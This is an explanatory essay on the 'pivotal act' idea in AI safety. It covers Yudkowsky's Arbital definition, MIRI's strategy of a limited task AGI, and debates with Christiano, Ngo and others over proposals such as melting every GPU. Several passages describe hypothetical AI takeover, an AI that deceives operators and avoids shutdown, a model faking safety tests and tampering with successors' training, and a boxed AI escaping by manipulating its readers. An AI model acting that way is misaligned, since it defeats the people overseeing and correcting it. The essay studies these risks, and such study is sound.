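# Pivotal acts in early AI safety thinking, and the objection that they imply large collateral damage

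## What is a pivotal act?

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that secures a good long-run outcome for humanity, or greatly raises the chance of one. Most people who discuss pivotal acts assume that whoever performs one has the help of a very powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, wrote up the idea in 2015. It is part of a view of the future in which the arrival of superhuman AI begins a period of extreme danger that somebody has to end.

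Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) use "superintelligence" for AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything, including science and war. Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers intend, and in this literature it means above all ensuring that the AI does not kill everyone. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) restates the main argument for fearing misaligned AI, drawn from the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. If it is also more capable than humanity, it can take control and pursue its goals even if people object. That would be an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

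Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to his entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. MIRI shifted from public outreach to mathematical research on safe AI in 2013, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, which the EA Forum dates to March 2009. Much of the argument over pivotal acts took place on LessWrong.

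The definition itself appeared on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky pitched to a programmer in 2014. The two started work in January 2015. In *Arbital postmortem* the programmer describes a plan for a better Wikipedia, with one page for each concept and a reading order that adapted to what the reader already knew. AI safety was the first subject they wanted to explain. They opened a private version to MIRI at the end of 2015, but for many months hardly anyone there except Yudkowsky used it, and the project ended in 2017. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the 2025 announcement that the pages had moved, estimates that he had written roughly a quarter of a million words on the site by then. *Eliezer's lost alignment articles*, by LessWrong's editors, says most of this writing deserved more readers. For years the definition sat on a slow, half-abandoned site while the phrase spread by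 word of mouth, which probably explains much of the later confusion.

### The definition and its guard

Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Events that make a large negative difference a billion years later are existential catastrophes. Almost no ordinary gain or loss would still matter after that long, but whether civilisation survived and how well it used its opportunities would. The page's second wording is easier to apply. It describes a pivotal act as one that upsets the gameboard, either by securing a win or by making one drastically more likely.

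Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term. *Guarded definition*, a companion page, says that when people expect pressure to stretch a concept, they reserve a term for the narrow meaning and ask others not to extend it. In the page's example, Alice argues that her study of supermarkets deserves money from an evolutionary biology programme because shoppers are natural objects and select their food, which makes it a study of "natural selection". Bob's group switches to a new phrase, "ecologically natural selection", for birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then applies the new phrase to supermarkets too, the page calls that "an unusually strong discourtesy".

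Yudkowsky expected research funding to create pressure to stretch the word "pivotal". For example, a funder who fears human extinction might offer grants for AI safety. An applicant would much rather write a paper on how robotic cars will put truck drivers out of work, because they can be sure of finishing it. To qualify, the applicant argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are worse at preventing an AI arms race. Yudkowsky objected that even if each step is true, the paper would have almost no effect on the final outcome, because countless other things also affect world economic growth and, through it, how friendly countries are to each other.

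Yudkowsky applied the same test to a more promising case, an AI confined so tightly that it can only output proofs of theorems its operators chose beforehand. A machine checks each proof and then discards it. This device might advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment, but the world would be in as much danger as before. He added that MIRI would make the device a high priority if anyone found a game-changing use for it.

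Yudkowsky's positive example is an AI that cannot model human minds in detail but can build molecular machinery. Its operators use it to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of thought takes under four days. The uploaded researchers would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail. But Yudkowsky counted the event as pivotal because these would be the only uploads in existence, and because replacing a race with unhurried work could by itself decide whether the future turns out well.

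### The deck of cards

Arbital illustrates the distinction with a deck of cards. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are bad ones, and the many other cards are lesser AI systems such as chess programs and voice assistants. The dealer keeps turning over cards until an ace appears or some other card stops the deal.

A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though it does not end the game. The uploaded researchers are supposed to be a card of this kind. A card that moves the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable, but not pivotal". A joker that prevents any ace from ever appearing is astronomically significant, Arbital's term for anything on this scale, but not necessarily good. Cards that add or remove a non-ace, or that make the dealing 1% faster or slower, do not count at all.

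If the deck holds ten aces and one of them is red, the first ace dealt has a one in ten chance of being red, whether the deck has forty other cards or four hundred. The speed of the deal doesn't matter either. Only the mix of aces matters, and whether a card stops the dealing. When others argued that companies will build voice assistants because consumers want them, Yudkowsky answered that companies may well do so, but the deck would still contain aces.

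The comparison has two weaknesses. First, an improvement of one percentage point falls outside the term and an improvement of eighty falls inside, but Arbital gives no threshold in between. Even one point matters a great deal when the whole future is at stake, as the phrase "highly desirable" reflects. Yudkowsky defended the rough division as a second-best method, writing that researchers would not need to sort projects by kind if they could compare solid estimates of how much each adds to the chance of success. Second, the comparison assumes that dealing the cards more slowly leaves the aces unchanged. If people use the extra time to turn black aces red, speed does matter, and a later dispute over the term was about exactly this.

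### What counts and what does not

Arbital sorts possible events into four classes. One of these events involves a Task AGI, a powerful AI that carries out limited tasks for its operators and does not run the world by its own judgement.

| Class | Arbital's examples |
|---|---|
| Potential pivotal acts | Enhancement of human intelligence that makes the best enhanced people clearly smarter than anyone else; a Task AGI that uploads human researchers, prevents all hostile superintelligences, or develops nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these results |
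| Borderline | A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 |
| Not significant on this scale | A cure for cancer; a proof of the Riemann hypothesis; a billion dollars made on the stock market; a very expensive and unreliable gain of 5 IQ points; robotic cars that leave drivers without work |
| Existential catastrophes | A misaligned AI that takes over the universe; a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the brain's algorithms and quickly leads to misaligned AI |

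Curing cancer would be wonderful, but it belongs in the third row because it would not help solve the alignment problem.

The entry on preventing hostile superintelligences adds in brackets that, "in the nice case", the AI would prevent them only temporarily and by strategies that cause "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage", meaning harm to people or property outside the target of the act. This qualification covers only the nice case, and Yudkowsky did not specify how much damage is acceptable or who would judge. The definition of a pivotal act sets no limit either, because it measures an act by its effects a billion years later and gives little weight to harm in the meantime. In another of his examples, robotic cars malfunction all at once and run down large numbers of pedestrians, but humanity buries its dead and moves on, and the event is not an existential catastrophe. By the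 same reasoning, an act could kill a great many people and still be pivotal.

Yudkowsky intended the concept mainly to help decide what sort of AI to build. It is easy to make something perfectly safe that can do nothing pivotal, and his examples were Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The goal is to find a pivotal act that a limited AI could perform, so that an AI restricted to that act would be much safer to build than an unrestricted one. He thought this was difficult because most interesting tasks seem to need general intelligence.

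### How the meaning shifted

"Pivotal" originally covered both good and bad events. A pivotal event was one that would make a large difference a billion years later, so an AI that destroys the world was on the same list as one that saves it. According to the dates on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, a long debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo appeared on the site on 15 November 2021 and brought the term to many new readers. Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out that the double meaning caused confusion, because people kept asking how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, and destroying the world looks far easier than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, Bensinger edited the Arbital page on 16 November to limit the term to good events, and LessWrong's current copy keeps that wording.

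The edit also removed a clause covering events that change "the future conditions under which a win or loss is determined". The new summary mentions only events that settle a win or drastically raise its probability. The uploaded researchers stayed on the page as the leading example, even though they fit the removed clause best, since their main effect is to change those conditions.

The term came to be used differently from its original definition. *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an explainer from the volunteer group AISafety.info, reports that people typically mean a unilateral action, taken with powerful AI, that aims to reduce the risk from AI by delaying progress or by limiting who can build dangerous systems. Its example is destroying important computing hardware. The crudest version is one developer forcibly stopping all the others, the plan that the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued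 against in 2022. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes a pivotal act as "a single, large world-changing act" that moves humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one.

Arbital's definition covers only acts that succeed, while these uses cover acts that aim to, so a failed attempt could count. The definition also doesn't require force or a single developer. It is less clear whether the act must involve AI. According to the AISafety.info explainer, Yudkowsky has stressed that he meant acts involving powerful AI, which would rule out a human attack on a laboratory. But the first item on Arbital's list is the enhancement of human intelligence, which need not involve AI.

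In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the LessWrong writer Raemon (2022) complained that the term was also being stretched in a different way, to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Raemon had begun to hear the term only in 2020, saw it spread with MIRI's published conversations of 2021, and suspected that most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition. Bensinger replied in the comments that delay can qualify, but only if a second step turns the extra time into a good outcome. For example, a six-year delay is enough if some other plan is sure to succeed provided humanity survives that long. Bensinger preferred acts that allow as much delay as needed, because forecasts that people will achieve something new within a fixed number of years so often fail.

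Johannes C. Mayer, another LessWrong writer, disputed the idea that a pivotal act amounts to conquest. In Mayer's *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* (2023), a pivotal act could be creating a powerful global institution that regulates AI effectively, or writing an article so clear and so readily shared that nobody who read it could build a misaligned AGI by accident. But Mayer conceded much of what worries critics. Ensuring that no misaligned AGI can arise anywhere takes a great deal of control over the world, even through regulation, and Mayer accepted that this is taking over the world "at least to a certain extent". On this account, the definition doesn't specify who holds the power or how they got it, and critics can fairly ask about both.

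### Whether to use the word

Some readers thought the term did harm even when people used it correctly. One commenter on Raemon's post argued that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and tempts people to look for heroic ones. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding layers of defence at many points, so that a failure in one place does not spread, rather than by one strong intervention. The commenter allowed that heroic firefighters may save the plant on a bad day, but said that most of its safety comes from elsewhere. On this view, "find a pivotal act" replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one.

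Bensinger answered that general rules about complex systems say little about a case with no precedent, and that people who trust such a rule will get no warning if this case is the exception. He saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without some major, deliberate action, and thought the tidy problem only looked harder because it forced people to be concrete. The commenter thought it highly implausible that no smooth path exists, but found it plausible that humanity will not take one without significant deliberate effort. The commenter added that developers will probably come to want parts of alignment for their own reasons, such as better performance, though this may not be enough for safety. They disagreed about how AI will develop, which a change of vocabulary would not settle. Raemon, who admitted to being confused about AI strategy in general, thought that anyone who dislikes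 the concept should drop the term rather than water it down, but that somebody still has to explain how a collection of helpful-sounding plans would together end the danger.

Others objected to guarding the term. One reader gave up on the Arbital page after a few paragraphs, protesting that a writer cannot simply declare something a discourtesy. The same reader guessed that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the page cites were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Another blamed the choice of words, arguing that "pivotal act" sounds like ordinary English and invites exaggeration, whereas something like "gigayear benefit" would be too ugly to misuse.

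A commenter on Mayer's post objected that the word "act" implies, without argument, that one action must remove the risk, when many steps by people and AI systems might reduce it gradually. The commenter added that the word makes the idea sound authoritarian to anyone in real politics. Mayer replied that any sequence of steps can go under a single name, as "upload a human" already covers thousands, and that a plan of many small actions over a long time would qualify if it saved humanity with very high probability. This reply is hard to fault logically, but it makes the term so broad that a treaty, a research programme and an attack on every rival laboratory could all be pivotal acts, even though they would cause very different amounts of damage.

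## Why did early researchers think one decisive act was needed?

The idea of a pivotal act grew out of a worry about timing. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI expected a period in which several groups could build an AGI that kills everyone and nobody could reliably stop them. MIRI called this the acute risk period, and a pivotal act would end it. The reasoning is scattered over several years of essays and conversations, but it comes to roughly this:

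1. A sufficiently powerful AGI that is not aligned will kill everyone, and nobody gets a second attempt.
2. The knowledge and hardware needed to build one keep spreading, so more and more groups will be able to do it.
3. A developer who builds only a weak, safe AI leaves the others free to build a dangerous one.
4. People cannot stop the others by ordinary means.
5. Therefore whoever has AGI first must use it to stop the rest before they catch up.

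The argument relies heavily on some assumptions missing from the list. The claim that the first failure is final is most plausible if AI ability jumps suddenly. Other people's AGIs threaten a world that already has safe ones only if attack is easier than defence. And a decisive act is practical only if the leader is far enough ahead to have time to carry it out.

### A deadline of months

On 5 September 2021, in a debate with Ngo that MIRI published that November, Yudkowsky said that at best there would be three months to two years in which only a very few actors had AGI. He was assuming that people had already solved many of the social problems, so that those few could choose not to scale their systems up until they destroyed the world. During that time, he argued, one of them would have to do something that would keep the world safe even after too many people had AGI code that would become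 deadly once somebody turned up its intelligence. He added that if this didn't take superintelligence, people could do it now, and he knew of no act that they could do now.

He gave another figure in June 2022, in a list of 43 reasons for expecting disaster. Two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, he wrote, five others will be able to as well. After that, increasingly weak actors will be able to do it with a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If the powerful actors all held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. He offered no calculation for either figure, so both are best read as one researcher's guesses about the pace of the race.

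He also dismissed AI that is merely harmless because of the deadline. He pointed out that building a sponge does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Facebook was his usual example of a rival because its AI research leaders openly rejected talk of AGI safety.

### A task AGI instead of an AI with human values

Even if the first AGI has to do something drastic, its builders must decide how much to ask of it. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligence works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then acts on it. Builders would ask much less of a task AGI, because they would leave decisions about the future to people.

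The preference for the smaller request comes from what Yudkowsky called the first critical try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, a failed attempt to align it leaves nobody to learn from the failure. Every extra ability the AI needs is one more thing to get right without practice. When Ngo suggested that the pivotal act could be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can, Yudkowsky objected that this would require an AI that could write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He preferred a superintelligence that only engineered microscopic machines, which he considered less dangerous, though still lethally so. He guessed that any workable method would consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about topics it did not need.

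MIRI (2017) made the plan explicit in a fundraising appeal that December. It worked backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each stage what would most likely have come before. To settle what a good future looks like, people would need a stable period to improve their judgement and solve the full alignment problem. Before that, somebody would have to end the acute risk period, because irreversible decisions made in a hurry would probably be catastrophic. Ending it would take some powerful new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get one in time was an AGI that automates a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks. MIRI called this "minimal aligned AGI", meaning an aligned AGI with the fewest abilities needed to end the acute risk period.

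Some readers took the phrase to mean an AGI with the bare minimum of alignment. Bensinger answered that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety and keep its abilities to a minimum. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrected another misreading by explaining that the chain was MIRI's picture of how things might go well, and that MIRI itself was not trying to build AGI. The developer might be anything from a small start-up to a multinational collaboration, but it would need tight security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI believed that no existing project met all its conditions.

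Nate Soares, who led MIRI for much of this period, gave the same advice in a footnote to *A central AI alignment problem*. He recommended aiming the first AGIs at "simple limited goals that end the acute risk period", then handing the future to some process that can reliably work out what powerful minds ought to pursue. He thought extrapolating human values would be prohibitively difficult as a first task, especially since he expected developers to be in a hurry. He also set a low standard for success, following Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

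The history of coherent extrapolated volition gives some support to this caution. In its most recently published version, an imagined parliament represents everyone's wishes. Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals it would be wise to give an AI, explains in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that this version gives a lot of extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake. He thinks an AI that carried it out faithfully would produce something far worse than extinction. The proposal was fairly prominent, but nobody noticed the flaw for many years.

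Not everyone agrees that the limited goal is easier. A task AGI has to be corrigible, meaning it is ready to let its operators correct it or shut it down. A researcher replying to Soares argued that corrigibility is not a very natural property and that nobody has defined it well even informally, and thought it would be easier to have an AI learn what its user wants. If so, limiting the task saves less work than MIRI supposed, because making the AI corrigible would still be the hard part.

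### Does the danger arrive suddenly?

Soares expected the danger to come in what he called a sharp left turn, when an AI's skills carry over far beyond its training but the good behaviour it learned in easier settings does not. The AI masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. In his illustration, a fictional company called OpenMind trains its systems in video games to let certain characters remove them from play, and concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the same AI tries to avoid shutdown and deceives its operators when that is useful.

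He also reported the usual objection that before a small team gets such an AI, some larger body such as a state will have a slightly worse one, good enough to prevent any single AGI from taking control of the future. Soares answered that natural selection worked on animals continuously, yet humans abruptly surpassed other animals in how fast and high they could travel and how much cargo they could carry.

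Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022). He considered natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape how an AI learns. Animal breeding seemed to him a closer analogy, and he thought that humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely have those traits. He also expected no sudden leap to machines that could overpower humanity with nanotechnology. He thought that by the time such systems existed, weaker ones would already have either killed people in more mundane ways or transformed research.

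Christiano still agreed with Yudkowsky that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He thought the world might become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, of AI's first large effects. He also accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he rejected the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before that try, and he accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims.

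The record up to the spring of 2026 favours gradual progress. In April of that year, the LessWrong writer lc reviewed Yudkowsky's list in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* and found that no sharp gain of the predicted kind had arrived, even though developers were already using AI heavily in AI research. On lc's account, safety methods only have to keep working from each version to the next, rather than from GPT-3 to a model many generations later.

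One reader answered that danger can appear suddenly even when ability grows smoothly. A model can stay harmless through many small improvements until one more lets it fake its safety tests and tamper with the training of its successors. This reply is fair, because steady progress makes a sharp jump in ability less likely but does not guarantee that developers will recognize the dangerous version in advance.

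### Must the rescue be a single act?

Christiano called the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating the risk convincingly. It could also consume what he called "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. None of these contributions has to be decisive on its own. If he is right, the case for a pivotal act has a false premise, namely that developers of fairly weak and safe systems only stand aside while others build a dangerous one.

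Christiano also objected that many of the acts Yudkowsky discussed depend on a decisive strategic advantage, meaning overwhelming hard power, which the laboratory then uses for something narrow such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see that as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard a covert takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. He admitted that a policy change on the scale required would be unusual in history, but he thought it was much more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was.

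That comparison is hard for Yudkowsky to rebut. He expects nearly every path to fail, so he cannot dismiss a treaty merely because treaties usually fail. He would have to show that diplomacy is even less likely to succeed than aligning an AGI on the first attempt, which he also considers unlikely. Christiano objects that Yudkowsky did not know enough about government to be so sure.

Christiano's hopes depend on AI becoming useful for alignment before it becomes deadly, and he said he was mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them. lc thinks events have supported Christiano's view. Companies train models on many short tasks, as Christiano predicted, and some of those tasks help with safety, such as catching other models that cheat. In the comments on lc's article, one critic replied that the models are far better at software development and AI research, which bring the danger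 closer, than at the conceptual work that alignment needs. Another reader thought the published results of automated safety research were stronger than those of automated research into making AI more capable. AI is speeding up both kinds of work, and nobody in that exchange settled which gains more.

The camps are also closer on speed than this suggests. Christiano calls a transition slow if a four-year doubling, normally of world economic output, comes before the first one-year doubling. A commenter on lc's article who had recently spoken to Christiano said he now gives that only a 40% chance.

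### Attack and defence

A world with many well-behaved AGIs might still have to survive a dangerous one. A single dangerous project could be fatal if attack is easier than defence. If defence is easier, a large civilisation equipped with AI can tolerate a few such projects, so nobody has to stop them all. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives the usual reason for expecting the attacker to win, which is that defenders must secure many weak points while an attacker needs to find only one.

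*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* drops the assumption that the AGI is misaligned. If AGI spreads to many owners and every AGI obeys its owner, the owners face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off at peace. They face it only once, because the first AGI to attack probably wins by hiding and rapidly improving its intelligence and weapons. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the pressure for a pivotal act. But according to the essay, if AI improves fairly slowly, an act that prevents others from building AGI will be "risky or bloody", presumably because the rivals will be nearly as strong by then.

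A commenter on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment* traced pivotal-act thinking to the belief that AI will be strong enough for a pivotal act long before anyone can trust it to expand industry and improve itself without limit. If trustworthy AI comes soon after powerful AI, the commenter argued, the larger civilisation outgrows the threat. The commenter expected defence to win. Even nuclear weapons would lose much of their threat if millions of drones and interceptors met each attempted attack, and people could also spread out into space and keep backups of their minds. Physics might allow a device with which a small group could destroy everything, but the commenter thought the much larger civilisation would discover it first and could enforce a ban.

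This optimistic picture applies only once a civilisation has built its millions of interceptors. An attack during the build-up would meet far fewer, so much depends on how early the first dangerous AGI appears. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, raised a different difficulty in October 2022, which is that the people in charge of a well-behaved AGI will mostly follow laws and customs, while an AGI that has escaped control will not.

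### How much of a lead does anyone have?

AGI could spread and be deadly whether or not any developer is ahead. But a developer can use a pivotal act to stop the others only if its lead gives it time to align its AGI and carry out the act before they catch up.

Leads in AI are short in 2026. Several companies compete near the frontier, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are close behind them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days such models took to match the scores of the best closed models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

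Other measures agree fairly well. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. In its ranking for 1 September, the top four models are closed and the next four are open. The lag is longer for hacking, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the best open-weight model with the closed frontier of half a year earlier.

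Raschka's figure of 93 days is almost exactly the bottom of Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years. The comparison is loose, because Yudkowsky meant AGI that its owners could make deadly, while Raschka's figure is based on test scores of released models. Companies may also have stronger models they haven't released. A lead in days is also a poor measure of a lead in power, because three months could open a wide gap if AI greatly accelerated its own development.

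Even so, the figures support the premise that dangerous abilities spread, since thousands of people can soon download what only a few companies had in the summer. But such short leads are a problem for the argument, because they leave the leader hardly any time to align an AGI, choose an act and carry it out. MIRI asked in 2017 for a project with time to spare, but with competition this close, a developer three months ahead that spends four months on safety work loses its lead.

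Governments might lengthen the window by halting AI development. lc notes that the requirements for training leading models have grown exponentially since 2022, and that making and running these models takes the close cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. lc argues that existing states could therefore halt AI for more than two years if they were serious, even allowing for better algorithms, and cites a later book by Soares and Yudkowsky themselves in support. A reader objected that such a halt would only delay the day when someone in a small country can build AGI with whatever chips are available.

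### Would stopping everyone else buy time?

MIRI expected the end of the acute risk period to open the way to a stable one, in which people could take as long as they needed. Cederborg doubts that stability would follow, and illustrates this with a deliberately generous scenario. A group of people who have enhanced their own intelligence builds a limited AI that uploads them and permanently removes the threat from all competing projects. The AI also keeps everyone calm and rational, and guarantees that any later AI will pursue exactly the goal its designers choose. The group can vote by majority to launch a "Sovereign AI", which would reorganise the world, or to take away the vote of any members whose enhancement has gone wrong.

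As a precaution, the group has tried each new method of enhancement on only a quarter of its members. After the upload, the newest quarter realise that their values have drifted from everyone else's, and that the others will vote them out of power if they find out. The newest members therefore have a reason to push for the immediate launch of a Sovereign AI, using a popular design that nobody has examined in depth. They are also the cleverest people in the group and probably the most persuasive. They can truthfully argue that waiting is dangerous, because the next round of enhancement might produce a mind with alien values.

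A highly intelligent group may still choose a bad goal. Cederborg draws an analogy with the moon programme, where putting a man on the moon and predicting the programme's effects on society take different skills. A group selected for the first skill may be no better than ordinary people at the second. The flaw in the parliamentary version of extrapolated volition shows how long a serious mistake can go unnoticed.

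Cederborg grants that every detail added to the scenario makes it less likely. But he offers it as a counterexample to the belief that a limited AI would guarantee time for reflection, and one plausible case is enough for that. One commenter objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time is not a pivotal act. Another pointed to Arbital's example of fifty uploaded researchers, which counts as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail.

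In Cederborg's other example, which involves no enhanced minds or hidden motives, millions of ordinary voters control the limited AI, and launching a Sovereign AI takes a two-thirds majority. Supporters of one design have that majority now, but a minority with different values grows every year. The supporters can launch at once and risk an undiscovered flaw, or wait and lose the power to decide. To buy time, a pivotal act would therefore have to remove rivals and also create an arrangement in which the people in control do not expect to lose by waiting.

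## Which acts were proposed, and could a weak AI perform any of them?

MIRI hoped to find the pivotal act that the least dangerous AI could perform. The literature contains only a handful of candidates, and four come up repeatedly: destroying the world's AI chips, running human researchers as very fast software, making people much more intelligent, and using AI to speed up alignment research.

### Melting every GPU

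Yudkowsky's usual example, which he gave Ngo in September 2021, was to build self-replicating nanomachines that work in the open air and use them only to melt all GPUs. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which companies train and run most AI, so it would be very hard to build a dangerous AGI while the machines kept destroying them. The AI would have to design these machines, which no human engineer can do, and make them find chips in buildings all over the world while leaving everything else alone. Aside from the harm of losing the chips, Yudkowsky considered this a poor choice because the open world is full of complicated details, and each one would take alignment work.

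One reader of the debate asked why making the nanomachines safe should be harder than making self-driving cars safe. The reader suggested that they could learn to recognise GPUs accurately, move by simple rules, copy themselves only from certain materials and obey a remote control. Another reader answered that people would have to align the AI that designs the machines, rather than the machines themselves. The first reader accepted this but thought people could still test the designs in simulations and sealed laboratories, and that the AI would need to know little beyond physics and chemistry.

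Yudkowsky had allowed that such a narrow engineer might be possible. AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and is no threat to anyone. He said people could perhaps design nanomachines safely with AlphaFold 3 if the task posed no problems different in kind from predicting proteins. He didn't expect this, but counted it among the more plausible miracles that anyone could describe in advance.

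He believed that every sufficient act lay outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people in politics will consider. He said he had another act in mind, which was easier to align but just as unacceptable. He used the GPU example so that he could discuss how much power an act needs and how shocking it would be, while truthfully telling anyone who was outraged that he did not advocate it. In his 2022 list he called it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" required. He explained that it had to be an overestimate, because otherwise burning the GPUs would be the smallest sufficient act and he could not disown it.

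He also used the example to test alignment proposals, by asking how each would align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thought many clever proposals failed immediately, because the system either could never do anything so powerful or, if it could, would not be easy to align. The test assumes that a sufficient act requires about that much power. If the easiest one requires far less, the test rejects methods that would have been good enough.

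### Uploading and enhancing people

Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers would be no cleverer than before, but they would run 10,000 times faster and so do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a calendar year. The AI would have to invent a brain scanner and a machine that runs the scans with very little error. It would be forbidden to model human minds in detail, so it would have to design the whole system without testing it on a simulated complete brain. The ban makes the AI safer but the job harder, because the first complete brain to run on the system would belong to one of the researchers.

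Enhancing human intelligence would require a less capable AI, or possibly none, since people might manage it with ordinary genetics and neuroscience. An AI that helped would need to understand genes and brains but not politics or persuasion. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he could think of only one pivotal act that somebody barely smarter than a human could perform, which was building an aligned AI. Enhancement would therefore be pivotal mainly because it might produce people able to solve alignment. It may be too slow, because genetic changes to embryos take about two decades to produce adult researchers, and Yudkowsky's deadline was at most two years after the first AGI.

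### Speeding up alignment research

Ngo's main suggestion was an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. It would be pivotal if it produced a reliable method in time for the developers of the most powerful systems to use it. Yudkowsky objected that the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology, which on his account makes this one of the most dangerous candidates, although it involves no weapons or nanotechnology.

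In November 2021 he raised the same objection with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter. He complained that "AI helps with alignment" sounds both safe and powerful only while it stays vague. It might mean a very intelligent system that gives people a textbook from the future, which would be powerful enough but could kill them, or help with reviewing the literature, which is safe but far too weak. If literature reviews could save the world, he said, people should already be spending $50 million on them.

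Shah was thinking of a system with extensive knowledge of how to connect the activity inside a neural network to concepts people understand. Yudkowsky had similar ideas and guessed that about 5% of them would work. But he thought better transparency would only give people stronger evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, and they still wouldn't know how to make one that wasn't.

Ngo also proposed that AI could monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without fearing a secret race, or that it could produce demonstrations alarming enough to make world leaders hold back progress. Yudkowsky replied that countries would never accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that the AI added little to the plan anyway. He thought sufficiently compelling arguments would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability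 to try to align.

### An act that nobody would name

Some critics complain that nobody has produced a workable act after years of discussion. One LessWrong commenter found most of the examples hard to believe, and added that a narrow AI is no help without a detailed plan, because people would have to work out the details themselves, and these are probably horribly complicated. A defender replied that every route to safety contains difficult steps, so it is fairer to compare how difficult the routes are.

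The complaint is serious because Yudkowsky said he preferred a different act but did not describe it, so nobody could check whether aligning an AI to perform it would be easier or how much harm it would do. Ngo admitted a similar gap in his own position, saying at the end of their first conversation that he should think more about which acts he would be willing to defend.

### Why Yudkowsky thought no weak act exists

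A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. Yudkowsky flatly denied in his 2022 list that any exists. He argued that people cannot stop every AGI project today because they face opponents who are roughly as capable as they are. He concluded that an AI could succeed only by doing something people could not work out for themselves, and that an AI capable of that would no longer be too weak to be dangerous. He compared such an AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents it.

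He thought that restricting the AI to a single skill would not help much. A system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because nearly everything it has learned applies to both. People might teach it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they could not make it excellent at driving red ones and unable to drive blue ones. By the same reasoning, an AI that can plan its way around obstacles to building nanomachines could also plan its way around its operators. He added that a skilled designer might one day build a system with the first ability but not the second, but that the first system produced by ordinary training would have both.

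The argument is weakest where it moves from "people cannot do this now" to "this takes dangerous intelligence". People fail at some tasks only because they have too little time or too few workers. Arbital's uploads are pivotal because they are ordinary researchers with far more time. If many fast AI systems of roughly human ability could supply the same labour, the act would depend more on the amount of labour than on superior intelligence. Yudkowsky could reply that such a large, fast workforce is itself dangerous, but that is different from claiming that each worker must be smarter than its operators.

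### The boxed theorem prover

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* shows how Yudkowsky expected proposals meant to be safe to fail. It is a dialogue between Alice, who wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who looks for ways it could escape. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob replies that it could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and proposes asking which of two policies would better get the world out of danger. Bob says that a hostile AI could use even that answer to steer events towards other hostile AIs.

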